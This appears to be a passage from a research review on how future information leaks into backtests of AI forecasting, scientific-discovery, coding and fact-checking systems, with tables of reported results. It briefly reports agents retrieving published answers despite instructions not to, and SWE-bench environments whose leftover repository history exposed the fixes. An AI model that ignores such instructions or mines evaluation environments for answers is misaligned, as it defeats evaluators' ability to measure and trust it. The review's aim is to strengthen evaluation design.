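Counting leaks shows how often a restriction fails, but measuring how much the failures change a forecaster's score requires a controlled comparison. Such a comparison changes only the restriction and keeps the questions the same, because some questions are much easier than others. Murphy reports in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that differences in difficulty account for 62% of the variation in scores, so they could easily hide the effect of a restriction.

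### Filtered and open search

Chai and colleagues tested Agentic Time Machine on 61 resolved questions from FutureX, a benchmark that publishes new forecasting questions every week. FutureX has four levels of difficulty, from choices between a few options to open-ended and numerical questions. The levels count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the total score, which runs from 0 to 100 (higher is better).

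Five models answered every question three times with the filter on and three times with unrestricted access to the web. They also answered without any tools.

| Model | No tools | Filtered tools | Open tools | Share of the open-tool gain that the filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.08 | 27.13 | 60.64 | 69% |
| GLM-5 | 11.75 | 30.94 | 67.45 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.39 | 35.02 | 69.11 | 58% |
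| GPT-5.4 | 15.06 | 33.13 | 64.39 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.78 | 22.80 | 47.81 | 66% |

Turning the filter on lowered the scores by 25 to 37 points. For Kimi-K2.5, the last column works out as follows:

- Gain from open tools: 60.64 − 12.08 = 48.56
- Gain from filtered tools: 27.13 − 12.08 = 15.05
- Share that disappears: (48.56 − 15.05) / 48.56 ≈ 69%

Much of this was clearly leakage. With open tools, GPT-5.4 gave the day's high for Apple shares and the close of Japan's Nikkei index correct to two decimal places in all three runs, which nobody could do from earlier evidence. With the filter on, it missed both figures every time. Questions at this hardest level also account for just over half of Kimi-K2.5's fall.

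Even with open tools, no model scored close to 100. Chai and colleagues found that some pages had disappeared or moved behind paywalls, that searches missed others, and that the models sometimes misread or discounted a page that contained the answer.

The 69% reflects over-blocking as well as leakage, because blocking safe pages also lowers the filtered score. In the labelled check, the page filter blocked 13% of safe pages. If this removed 13% of Kimi-K2.5's gain from legitimate evidence, a perfect filter would have left a gain of 15.05 / 0.87 ≈ 17.3 points, and leaks would explain 64% of the open-tool gain. If over-blocking removed a third of the legitimate gain, leaks would explain 54%. The loss could well be larger than the share of safe pages blocked, since a filter with access to the answer may block the most accurate predictions. Any leaks that the filter missed would raise the filtered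 score and so lower the estimate of leakage.

The open searches had no date limit either, so the experiment shows what happens when a tester does nothing to stop leaks. It does not measure how much a language-model filter adds to an ordinary date filter.

### The match with live results

Chai and colleagues also argue that filtered scores predict live performance. They compared scores on the 61 old questions with live FutureX scores from one week in May 2026 and reported a correlation of 0.92 over 11 data points.

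Those points come from only five methods. Three of them appear three times, once for each run on the old questions, but each has a single live score, so the repeats add no information about live performance.

| Method | Filtered score, old questions | Live score |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues' multi-agent system (GPT-5.4) | 39.51 | 46.36 |
| Majority vote of five GPT-5.4 runs | 36.81 | 42.08 |
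| Majority vote of three GPT-5.4 runs | 36.04 | 45.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.13 | 43.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 27.13 | 38.28 |

With one point per method, the correlation is still 0.89, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.99. Four of the five methods use GPT-5.4, and the correlation among those is 0.58, though four points are too few for a reliable estimate. Most of the apparent agreement between the two tests comes from Kimi-K2.5 scoring lowest in both.

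A test that leaked later information might have given the same result, since Kimi-K2.5 also scored below GPT-5.4 with unfiltered tools. Chai and colleagues don't report the correlation between unfiltered and live scores, so it is unclear whether the filter made the old questions a better guide to live performance.

A high correlation also does not show that the filtered scores are at the right level, since adding ten points to every one of them would leave the correlation unchanged. All five methods scored 5 to 11 points higher live than with the filter. Over-blocking could cause this gap, but so could easier live questions. The multi-agent system's live score ranged from 26 to 52 over four weeks.

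### An archive in place of the web

Wang and colleagues compared restrictions with each other, not with an open web. Eight models answered the 287 FABench questions in four settings: without search, with the frozen archive alone, with screened web search alone, and with both. They were scored on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.42 with both sources, which corresponds to a Brier score of (1 − 0.5842)² ≈ 0.173.

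| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.33 | 57.57 | 58.33 | 58.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.04 | 56.48 | 57.42 | 57.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.39 | 56.36 | 57.81 | 57.23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.31 | 50.48 | 50.92 | 51.78 |
| Average of all eight | 52.98 | 55.66 | 56.51 | 56.43 |

Every model did better with search than without it in all three search settings. Searching only the archive gave an average gain of 2.7 points, about four fifths of the gain from searching both sources. The archive holds only text from before t0, so this gain cannot come from reading later reports.

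Screened web search scored slightly higher than the archive for all eight models. On the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting, its average lead was 0.92 points, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 1.77. If web search had leaked many answers, its lead should have been much larger. If the two sources were otherwise equally useful, complete leaks on about 4% of the questions would be enough to produce the observed lead.

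But the web includes pages from companies, regulators and trade publications that the news archive lacks, and these would raise scores without any leak. The results by subject fit this explanation. The web led by 3 to 4 points on technology, health and culture, where such pages often contain the decisive evidence. It had no lead on finance or economics, even though websites constantly update pages of prices and statistics, which could leak later information. These results don't rule out leaks, because a regulator's page about a planned drug approval may later be updated to report the approval.

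Wang and colleagues treat the web's lead as the most that missed leaks could have added. That holds only if leak-free web search would have done at least as well as the archive, and it might not have. The reviewer withheld many pages, and some of the extra pages it let through were misleading. For example, one question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by 15 September. Web search returned a launch window relayed on social media, and four models raised their forecasts to between 50% and 75%. With the archive, no model went above 40%. The launch did not happen. If leak-free web search would have scored one point lower than the archive, leaks must have added nearly two points to produce the observed lead.

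Reading the search logs would be a more direct check. Wang and colleagues identified 16 questions on which the models consistently did better with the web, compared with about four expected by chance. They include whether Kimi K3 would be released by the end of July and what revenue Intel would report. Any missed leaks would probably be concentrated in the pages the models received for these questions.

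### Whether clean retrieval helps

If legitimate evidence did not help models forecast, any improvement from search would be a sign of leakage. The published comparisons disagree about this:

| Comparison | Models | Questions | Material supplied | Brier score without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Eight, mostly released in mid to late 2026 | 287 across nine subjects | Archive that the model searches | About 0.22 and 0.20 on average |
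| Ye and colleagues | Nine small or medium-sized open models | 216 prediction markets | Reddit posts that the model searches | Lower for eight of nine |
| El Lahib and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 93, each with a page that revealed the answer | About 73 clean pages per question | 0.244 and 0.242 |

Ye and colleagues ran each of their models five times. With retrieval, Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement in Brier score, which fell by 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179, and it chose the right side in 73% of markets instead of 65%. Accuracy rose for seven of the nine models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 66% to 60%, but its Brier score still improved because its wrong forecasts were less confident. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse on both measures, and its Brier score rose from 0.256 to 0.318.

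The choice of markets probably inflates these gains, since the test included only markets where Reddit strongly supported the side that won. The instructions also differed. Without retrieval, the model was told little more than to predict an event's probability. The retrieval agent also got advice on how to forecast. It had to choose a starting probability from one of five categories, such as 5% to 20% for an outcome within a narrow numerical range, and then adjust it to fit the evidence.

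That advice could improve a forecast even if the search found nothing, and Llama-3.2-3B's results suggest that it did. In an average run, the agent rated its evidence as "none" for 185 of the 216 markets. Its Brier score still fell from 0.375 to 0.292, while its accuracy barely changed.

In an experiment with earlier cutoffs, Qwen3-8B gained about 0.04 from retrieval whether it forecast a quarter of the way through a market's life or at the end. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that early discussion already contains most of the useful evidence, but the gain would also stay constant if it came from the agent's instructions. They could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model the instructions with an empty evidence report.

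FABench is stronger evidence on this point because its instructions hardly change between settings, but its gains are not universal either. Wang and colleagues also tested three models on 232 questions set at 1 March 2026, with at most 20 tool calls per question instead of 100. The archive lowered the Brier Index of two of them. One was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose index fell from 54.1 to 52.6, though it had risen from 53.8 to 57.2 with the archive on the July questions. The tighter limit may have contributed, since the models that read the most pages in July also tended to gain the most. The questions differed too, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

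In the search-engine audit, El Lahib and colleagues gave the model a large batch of pages found with fixed queries, so it could not run its own searches to follow up on what it read. They kept only pages with no information from after the cutoff date. This removed about a quarter of the pages for the 2025 questions, including some where the later information was irrelevant, and may have removed useful articles.

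The audit may also have been too small to detect a real benefit. The average gain from FABench's archive is about 0.025 on the Brier scale. Suppose that the effect of clean pages on a question's squared error varied with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 93 questions, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × 0.2 / √93 ≈ 0.04

A gain as large as FABench's could therefore have gone unnoticed.

*AIA Forecaster* reports a more direct test of how much the search method matters. The same system answered the same questions using two commercial search services. With each service, the model either wrote three queries in advance or chose each search as it went.

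| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Weaker service, three queries in advance | 0.1217 |
| Weaker service, model directs the search | 0.1182 |
| Stronger service, three queries in advance | 0.1174 |
| Stronger service, model directs the search | 0.1140 |

The weakest search method did hardly better than no search, as did the audit's clean pages. Letting the model direct the search improved results with both services. But the date limits on these searches sometimes let through information from after the chosen date, and a model that searches more has more chances to find it, so some of the improvement may come from leaks.

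*AIA Forecaster* also suggests why two earlier studies, by Karger and colleagues and by Schoenegger and colleagues, found no benefit from search. Many tests give the model the current prediction-market price, which already reflects much of the news and so leaves less for search to add. The paper's own results only partly support this explanation. On questions from prediction markets, search lowered the Brier score by 0.031 when the model did not have the price (from 0.116 to 0.085) and by 0.028 when it did (from 0.103 to 0.075). The price improved the forecasts, but search helped nearly as much with it as without it, so the poor search methods in the earlier studies seem a better explanation.

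Forecasts also depend on what the documents contain. One FABench question was whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% in July 2026, and the bank raised it. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and gave a 60% to 83% chance that the rate would stay the same. When they could search the archive, which contained reports of a split vote, the governor's guidance and rising inflation, they all put the chance at 30% or less.

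Search results from Reddit made answers less accurate on questions about which song would top the US Billboard chart. Most songs never reach number one, and a model without search usually answered "no" and was right. With search, it found fans predicting success for their favourites and treated their enthusiasm as evidence. Across eight models, Ye and colleagues found that retrieval caused a net loss of 31 correct answers on entertainment markets and a net gain of 16 on sports markets.

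Clean retrieval can therefore help, so better scores with search are not in themselves a sign of leakage. The benefit depends on whether earlier documents contain decisive evidence and whether the model can find it and judge it well.

### Running the same forecast live and later

Each of these comparisons measures a mixture of effects:

| Comparison | What the difference in scores includes |
|---|---|
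| Filtered and open web | Leaks removed, and legitimate evidence lost |
| FABench archive and no search | The value of the archived evidence to that model |
| Screened web and archive | Missed leaks, and differences in coverage and ranking |
| Reddit agent and no retrieval | The value of the posts, and the effect of the longer instructions |

None of these comparisons shows what the same agent would have forecast at t0 using the web as it was then. Murphy acknowledges in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that its backtest "does not establish live forecasting performance". Chai and colleagues tested live, but on different questions. Liptay and colleagues came closer by comparing live and archived research, but a different agent did the live research.

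The missing experiment would have the same agents forecast the same questions twice. On the chosen date, t0, each agent would forecast open questions using the live web, and the testers would save every page it received. Once the outcomes were known, the testers would repeat the forecasts with a filter or an archive. If the agents scored better the second time, leaks probably helped them more than any lost evidence hurt them, and if they scored worse, the restriction had probably removed too much.

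Leaks and over-blocking could cancel out, so similar scores would not prove that the restriction worked. The saved pages would help to distinguish leaks from over-blocking. If the filter rejected a saved copy, that would clearly be over-blocking, because an agent had legitimately read that page at t0. The testers could also compare the pages from the second run with the saved copies to look for text added later.

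An agent's forecasts vary between runs, so each agent would need several runs at both dates. The model also has to stay the same, which is easier to ensure if the testers can download and keep it than if a company may update or withdraw it. The test would also need many questions. With 233 questions, Wang and colleagues could measure the difference between the archive and the screened web for GPT-6 Astra only to within about 1.2 points on the Brier Index. Narrowing that margin to half a point would take about 1,400 questions.

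## Evidence from science, code, fact-checking and economic data

Researchers also set cutoff dates when they test whether software can anticipate a scientific finding, repair a program, judge a claim or analyse economic figures. Many records in these fields, such as papers, code changes, fact-checks and statistical series, carry a correct date that does not show when the information became public.

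### Time-slicing in discovery research

Literature-based discovery, which looks for unnoticed connections between published findings, used cutoff dates long before language models existed. Its founding example is Don Swanson's 1986 work on fish oil and Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder of the fingers and toes. Some papers linked fish oil to lower blood viscosity and others linked the disease to higher viscosity, but nobody had connected the two findings. Later research confirmed the connection, according to Preiss and Stevenson (2017), *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*.

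For decades, developers tested a new system by giving it the papers from before a known discovery and checking how high that discovery ranked among its suggestions. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, objects that the field has relied on the same few discoveries throughout. Developers know which answers they are aiming for, and success on a few cases is weak evidence of success on others.

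Time-slicing tests a system on many links at once:

1. The tester chooses a cutoff year.
2. The system receives only papers published up to that year.
3. The tester lists pairs of concepts that appear together in later papers but never did in earlier ones.
4. The system's score depends on how many of those pairs it predicted.

Preiss and Stevenson used biomedical papers up to the end of 2005 and scored their system against 1,193,495 pairs that first appeared in later papers. The system needed a list of terms too general to be informative, such as "patient". They compiled this list from papers up to 2000, so it added no information from after the 2005 cutoff.

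Moreau considers time-slicing an improvement but argues that most of the new pairs are not discoveries. Some papers mention the Ebola virus together with professional burnout, for example, and others mention Alzheimer's disease together with the elderly. A system can therefore score well by predicting which topics researchers will mention together.

### A recent test with a language model

In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) test a system that predicts a more specific target, the type of relation between two biomedical concepts, such as a drug preventing a disease. They extracted about 7.1 million relations from the literature and dated each by the year it first appeared. They trained the system on relations known by 2020 and scored it on those that appeared later.

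One version of the system uses only the network of known relations and how it grew over time. The other adds a language model, Mistral-7B, which reads 20 sentences about each concept from papers published before the cutoff. None of these sentences mentions both concepts. The table averages the results over all relation types. Recall is the share of later relations that the system predicted, and precision is the share of its predictions that later papers reported.

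| System | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 6.9% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Best earlier method from outside the team | 27.4% | 40.6% | 29.2% |
| Network only | 46.1% | 60.2% | 51.0% |
| Network and language model | 60.7% | 53.8% | 51.2% |

Adding the language model raised recall by nearly 15 percentage points but lowered precision, so the F1 score, which combines the two, barely changed. The higher recall may also come partly from leakage, because Besold and colleagues applied their date limit only to the sentences they supplied to the model. The version of Mistral-7B they used came out in May 2024, more than three years after the cutoff, and its training text could have included papers that reported the relations in the test. They call this very unlikely but accept that they cannot rule it out. Without the language model, their method is much less exposed to leakage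 and still has most of its advantage over earlier methods.

They also ran the larger system with cutoffs of 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found nearly identical patterns of recall over the ten years after each cutoff. They conclude that the predictability of science has a stable structure. But all three runs used the same 2024 language model, whose training text could have covered all three decades, so memory could also have made the results similar.

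Precision is hard to interpret in any time-sliced test, because a prediction that nobody has reported may still be true. Besold and colleagues therefore had three new predictions tested in a laboratory, which confirmed two. Like a live forecast, this avoids leakage. But biologists had picked the three from about 1.5 million predictions, so the result doesn't show how often the predictions are right in general.

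### Research ideas and the papers behind them

Newer tests have language models generate whole research ideas. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) limited the papers a model could read to those from before June 2023 and compared its ideas with 27,589 papers published from then until December 2025. With access to the earlier papers, 81% of its ideas matched at least one later paper, against 42% without. The model's training cutoff was December 2023, six months after the chosen date, so it may have been trained on some of the papers used to score it. Jiang calls this gap a safety margin, but it makes the test less safe. The same model produced both sets of ideas, so memory alone doesn't explain the difference, but reading the earlier papers could have prompted it to recall later ones.

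A paper's reference list can reveal its main idea even if every work on the list predates the paper. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gave models the references from each of 643 papers, keeping only works published before the paper itself, and asked them to guess the paper's main idea. Depending on the model and the field, 3.4% to 15.0% of guesses matched. The researchers who wrote each paper probably chose many of its references because they already had the idea, whereas someone working before the paper existed would have faced the whole literature. The test therefore measures how well a model can infer an idea from a well-chosen reading list, which is easier than finding the idea unaided.

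### Reviews, citation counts and revised preprints

A later review article may state the finding a model is supposed to reach, and a database entry for an old paper often links to newer papers that cite it. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tests agents on conclusions from published Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) report in *BioStudyBench* that agents sometimes retrieved the published conclusion "even when instructed not to". The benchmark therefore filters search results by the review's publication date and blocks the review itself.

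Li and colleagues use similar controls in their own test of 25 analysis tasks, which are based on biomedical studies that first appeared between July and September 2026. The agent receives a research question and must find and analyse public data. Its literature tools apply the cutoff date to each search, recheck the date of every returned record and remove links to citing papers. The second check is necessary because some databases enter 1 January when the exact date is missing, so a paper from August 2026 could appear to predate a June cutoff.

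None of the 8,071 records the tools returned had a date after the cutoff. This confirms that the filter worked on the recorded dates, but not that those dates were correct. Li and colleagues also had to establish when each finding first became public, and they excluded 95 candidate papers because an earlier preprint existed.

Even without a leak, a model may reach the published result by guessing. GPT-6 Sol was given only the research questions from a larger set of 2,131 papers from after its training cutoff. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that showed an effect. In the 25 tasks, models passed 24% to 51% without data or tools and 56% to 95% with them. A test of discovery therefore needs a run without data to show how much a model could have guessed.

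Citation counts can also leak later information. Today's count for a 2015 paper reflects a decade of other researchers' judgments, so it can reveal which ideas turned out to matter. *PreScience* (2026), a dataset for forecasting research, uses each author's and reference's citation counts from the day the paper appeared. *LLM4Impact* (2026) uses counts from the paper's publication year. If that means the end of the year, the count for a paper published in January could include eleven months of later citations.

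Researchers post preprints before formal publication and can later revise them. The repository arXiv keeps the original submission date, so a tester who combines that date with the latest text may give a model results that the authors added years later. In *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), about 29% of 148,150 arXiv records had been revised at least once. Its test of past predictions uses only papers still in their first version. This avoids the problem but discards many papers, and it may favour those that needed no correction.

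Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, keep revised papers but admit only versions with a verified release date before the cutoff. Their agent had to prove 51 published mathematical results under three search conditions:

| Search available to the agent | Complete proofs |
|---|---|
| None | 18 (35%) |
| Titles and abstracts of versions released before the cutoff | 20 (39%) |
| Live web | 29 (57%) |

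Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the live web may have supplied some of the published proofs. But it also gave the agent the full text of earlier papers, while the restricted search gave it only abstracts, so the nine extra proofs can't all be counted as leaks. A third search condition with full texts from before the cutoff would separate the two effects.

Later papers can also make a system's judgments unfair. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that criticised papers for not citing work that did not yet exist. Its developers now limit the reviewer to papers published at least three months before the submission. This limit also hides a competing paper published two months before the submission, which the authors might reasonably have been expected to know.

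### Later history in code repositories

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark uses 500 past fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The agent receives a description of the bug and the project's files as they stood before the fix.

These projects use Git, a program that stores every saved change with its date and a description. Restoring the files to an earlier state leaves the later changes in the stored history unless someone removes them. One of those changes is the fix the agent is supposed to write.

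In 2025, researchers reported that some SWE-bench environments still contained such later history. *SWE Bench Verified Evaluation Loopholes Allow Agents to Access Future Repository State*, mustaphah's summary of the findings, describes cases where this history included "either solutions or detailed approaches to solving problems", which an agent could find by looking through the project's log. A member of the SWE-bench team said that the maintainers' code for removing later history had missed some of it. The maintainers have since fixed the code. It is unclear how many published scores were affected.

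Testers who run the benchmark have added their own protections. Epoch AI's setup for *SWE-bench Verified* deletes all history from after the original bug report and blocks internet access. The agent can still read earlier changes, as a programmer at the time could have.

In its own tests, Cursor, which makes a code editor, removes the whole version history, gives the agent a single snapshot of the files and restores the history only for scoring. This is easier to get right because nobody has to decide which changes are too late, but it also removes legitimate evidence about why the code was written as it was. Cursor lets the agent reach selected sites that distribute software packages. Those sites would need a date limit too, because they could hold a later release of the same project with the bug already fixed.

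### Evidence that already contains the verdict

An automated fact-checker is most useful when a claim is new and nobody has published a verdict on it. If a test supplies evidence from after the claim, the fact-checker may succeed by copying an existing verdict. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) classifies evidence as leaked if it relies on an existing check of the same claim or gives information that was unknown when someone made the claim.

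By this definition, some later articles are acceptable. One claim, dated 2 March 2016, was that a Coca-Cola campaign included a bottle for the Ku Klux Klan. Glockner and colleagues accept an article from 30 March because it describes the same incident without mentioning the false claim or anyone's check of it. A strict cutoff would exclude that article, but is easier to apply because nobody has to judge whether each later article depends on the verdict.

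*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a widely used dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators gathered evidence using a Google search limited to pages from before the claim, and could not use the fact-checking article itself.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe the protection as approximate. Google sometimes misdates pages, and when annotators could not find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, which could be several days later. About 6% of answers in one part of the dataset came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the same claim. Some of those articles may have been public before the recorded date. A date limit can't remove such articles, so a tester who wants evidence without a verdict also needs to block fact-checking sites.

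In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured how well the date limit worked. AVeriTeC stores an archived copy of each source, but a copy made after the claim cannot show whether the page existed before it, so they searched the pages for publication dates. They found a usable date for 2,232 of 5,565 answers, of which 419 (18.8%) had a source dated after the claim. They did not check a sample of the dates by hand, and the rate among the other answers is unknown.

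Lu and Setiawan then compared a model's accuracy with all the evidence and with only the evidence they could date to before the claim. Accuracy was 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with the restricted set. They attribute only about half of the difference, 3.1 percentage points, to later information. The restricted set also had less evidence, because they had to drop answers without a reliable date. On another dataset, QuanTemp++, where only 4.1% of the answers came from after the claim, the restriction made almost no difference to accuracy.

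Comparisons between systems can also be unfair if only some of them follow the date limit. *ClaimCheck* (2025) restricts its own web search to documents from before each claim, but compares its system with two rivals that have no such setting. A rival's higher score could come from better reasoning or from evidence published after the claim.

A date limit on evidence also does not affect what the model remembers. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) required all evidence to predate the claim, but only 22 of its test claims were newer than the training cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

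The verdict on a claim can depend on the date. Facebook removed posts saying that people had made Covid-19 in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021, when the hypothesis had begun to receive serious attention. Lu and Setiawan use this case to show that the evidence available to a fact-checker can change while the claim stays the same. A test with an April 2020 cutoff should therefore score a system against what the evidence supported then, not against a later verdict.

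### Revised figures under their original dates

Enron's restated earnings, which Paleka and colleagues cite, show how company records can leak later information. A database may list the restated 1998 figure under 1998, although Enron did not publish it until 2002. A model with a mid-2000 cutoff would then receive the corrected figure, when investors at the time had only the original.

A vintage database prevents this by keeping every published version of a figure together with its release date. ONS's September revisions to UK growth show the difference:

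| Quarter | Growth reported in August 2026 | Growth reported from 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| April–June 2026 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

With a cutoff of 1 September 2026, the database should return 0.2% for the 2025 quarter and 0.4% for the 2026 quarter. An ordinary database downloaded in December could return 0.0% and 0.5%. The model would then receive data showing that growth had stopped in mid-2025, although the official figures on 1 September still showed slow growth.

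The rule is to use the last version released before t0, which is not always the first. A forecaster on 1 October would have known about the September revision, so supplying the original 0.4% would withhold public information.

The question also needs to specify which release of the data will settle it. The answer to whether growth in the second quarter of 2026 exceeded 0.45% is "no" on the August figure and "yes" on the September one. A tester who gives the model the right data but scores it against the wrong release can count a good forecast as a mistake.

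Release delays cause errors even when nobody revises a figure. *TEMPO* (2026), a method for training models to respect a cutoff date, has a second model check the dates that a forecaster gives for its evidence. The check allows for the one to two months that companies usually take to report earnings after a quarter ends. A database that dates first-quarter earnings to 31 March would give a model with a 1 April cutoff a result that the company might not announce until May.

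### The date described and the date known

These failures all happen because each record has both a date it describes and a date it became public, and the tester has filtered by the wrong one or has only one of them.

| Record | What it describes | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| UK growth of 0.5% | April–June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Enron's changed earnings for 1998 | 1998 | 2002 |
| A 2015 paper's current citation count | A paper from 2015 | As the citing papers appeared |
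| A result added to a preprint | A paper with an older submission date | When the authors released the revised version |
| A bug fix | A fault in an earlier version of the program | When the developers published the fix |
| A fact-checker's verdict | A claim made earlier | When the fact-check appeared |

A cutoff has to apply to the right-hand column, but an analyst still needs the middle column to know which quarter a growth figure refers to.

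Many records lack a reliable public date, so testers have to estimate one. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the earliest date on which someone could have verified a statement publicly. For a court decision, this is the day the court released it, not the day of the events in the case. When the date is uncertain, the model must choose the latest plausible one, which catches more leaks but may wrongly flag statements that were public before the cutoff. *TEMPO* treats undated statements as safe, which avoids wrongly flagging them but misses some leaks. Two audits of the same forecasts could therefore report different leak rates if they handle missing dates differently.

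## What the model already remembers: tests of instructed forgetting

All the controls described so far act on what a model reads during a test, so they fail if the model learned the outcome in training. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for past US economic figures without giving it any documents. For 1990 to September 2023, just before its stated training cutoff, its answers were wrong on average by 0.03 percentage points for the monthly unemployment rate and 0.6% for the daily closing value of the S&P 500 share index. For dates after the cutoff, the average errors rose to 0.26 points and 17%.

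A model that remembers the 2019 unemployment rate could "forecast" it even with an empty archive. Economists say a forecast has look-ahead bias when it uses information from after its date. Here the information is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Choosing a date after training ended

The usual safeguard is to set t0 after the model's training cutoff, but the stated cutoff is only approximate.

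An early study, *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), found that a model's knowledge can stop at different dates for different sources. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well several open models predicted the text of each version. The version that a model predicts best marks its "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. The RedPajama models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet they best predicted versions from 2019. The researchers traced such gaps to new web crawls that contain many old copies of pages, and to software that fails to remove near-duplicates.

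A tester cannot use a model's effective cutoff to decide which dates are safe to test. The training data for the RedPajama models still included the 2023 pages, so later information could leak into a test that is set in 2020.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked language models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. They then used a statistical method to find the dates at which each model's answers got abruptly worse.

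| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Asking the models for their cutoffs was even less reliable. Grok-4 answered November 2023, a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021. The dates when measured scores dropped are not safe limits either. After September 2023, gpt-oss-120b still averaged 0.19 out of 2, so its training data may have included some later events.

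Developers also tune a model after its main training, often with newer material. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) note in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* that the main training text of Meta's Llama 2 ended in September 2022, but its tuning data ran to July 2023. Lopez-Lira and colleagues see no evidence that such tuning extends a model's knowledge, while Paleka and colleagues think it could leak a little newer information.

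Paleka and colleagues give a possible example of knowledge beyond a stated cutoff. They tested a version of GPT-4o whose stated cutoff was October 2023. When they asked it for the date of President Biden's 2023 meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, at a summit in San Francisco. Officials did not announce the meeting until 8 November, but the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. The model may therefore have guessed the date, and they say they cannot confirm that it had information from after its stated cutoff.

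They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, since the model can't contain later information unless someone changes it. Testers can easily rule out changes to a model they download, but a company could update a model that runs on its own servers or add newer facts to its standing instructions. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude chatbot reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024.

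The release date rules out every earlier event, including the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers who want to use such events must either use a model trained only on text from before them or tell an ordinary model to forget them.

### Recall, inference and judgement

Suppose a tester tells a current model to act as if it were December 2007 and forecast the US economy, and it predicts a deep recession. It could have reached this answer in three ways:

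- **Direct recall.** It remembers the growth figures for 2008 and 2009.
- **Inference from remembered consequences.** It does not retrieve the figures, but it remembers that banks failed and interest rates fell to zero, which makes it pessimistic.
- **Ordinary good judgement.** It sees falling house prices and rising defaults in the evidence from 2007 and draws the right conclusion.

Only the third is forecasting. An instruction to forget might prevent the first without affecting the second, which is harder to detect because the model doesn't have to mention anything from after 2007.

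### Asking for the answer of an earlier year

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two such instructions. The first told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it had never learned about anything later, even things that now seemed obvious. The second allowed it to think step by step internally but forbade it to reason from any later "information, event, or trend". Both asked for the answer without an explanation.

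They tried the instructions on three types of question, with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o:

| Type | Number | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president? (2022) | 82.5% |
| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (2010) | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | In what year will Tokyo hold the Olympics? (2018) | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last example is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. An instruction succeeded if it made the model change its answer to a factual or counterfactual question, or moved its definition closer to the older meaning on a semantic one.

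The high score on factual questions is weak evidence of forgetting. A model that has memorized every president's dates in office can name the president in 2022 without ignoring anything about later years. Counterfactual questions are harder because the model has to detect that its answer depends on the pandemic, which the question does not mention.

Models trained to reason at length did better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on about 71% of them and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. But a model can also answer "2020" by remembering the pandemic and working out what someone in 2018 would have expected. That may be enough for a historical role-play, but in a forecasting test, the tester needs to know what the model itself would have concluded from the evidence.

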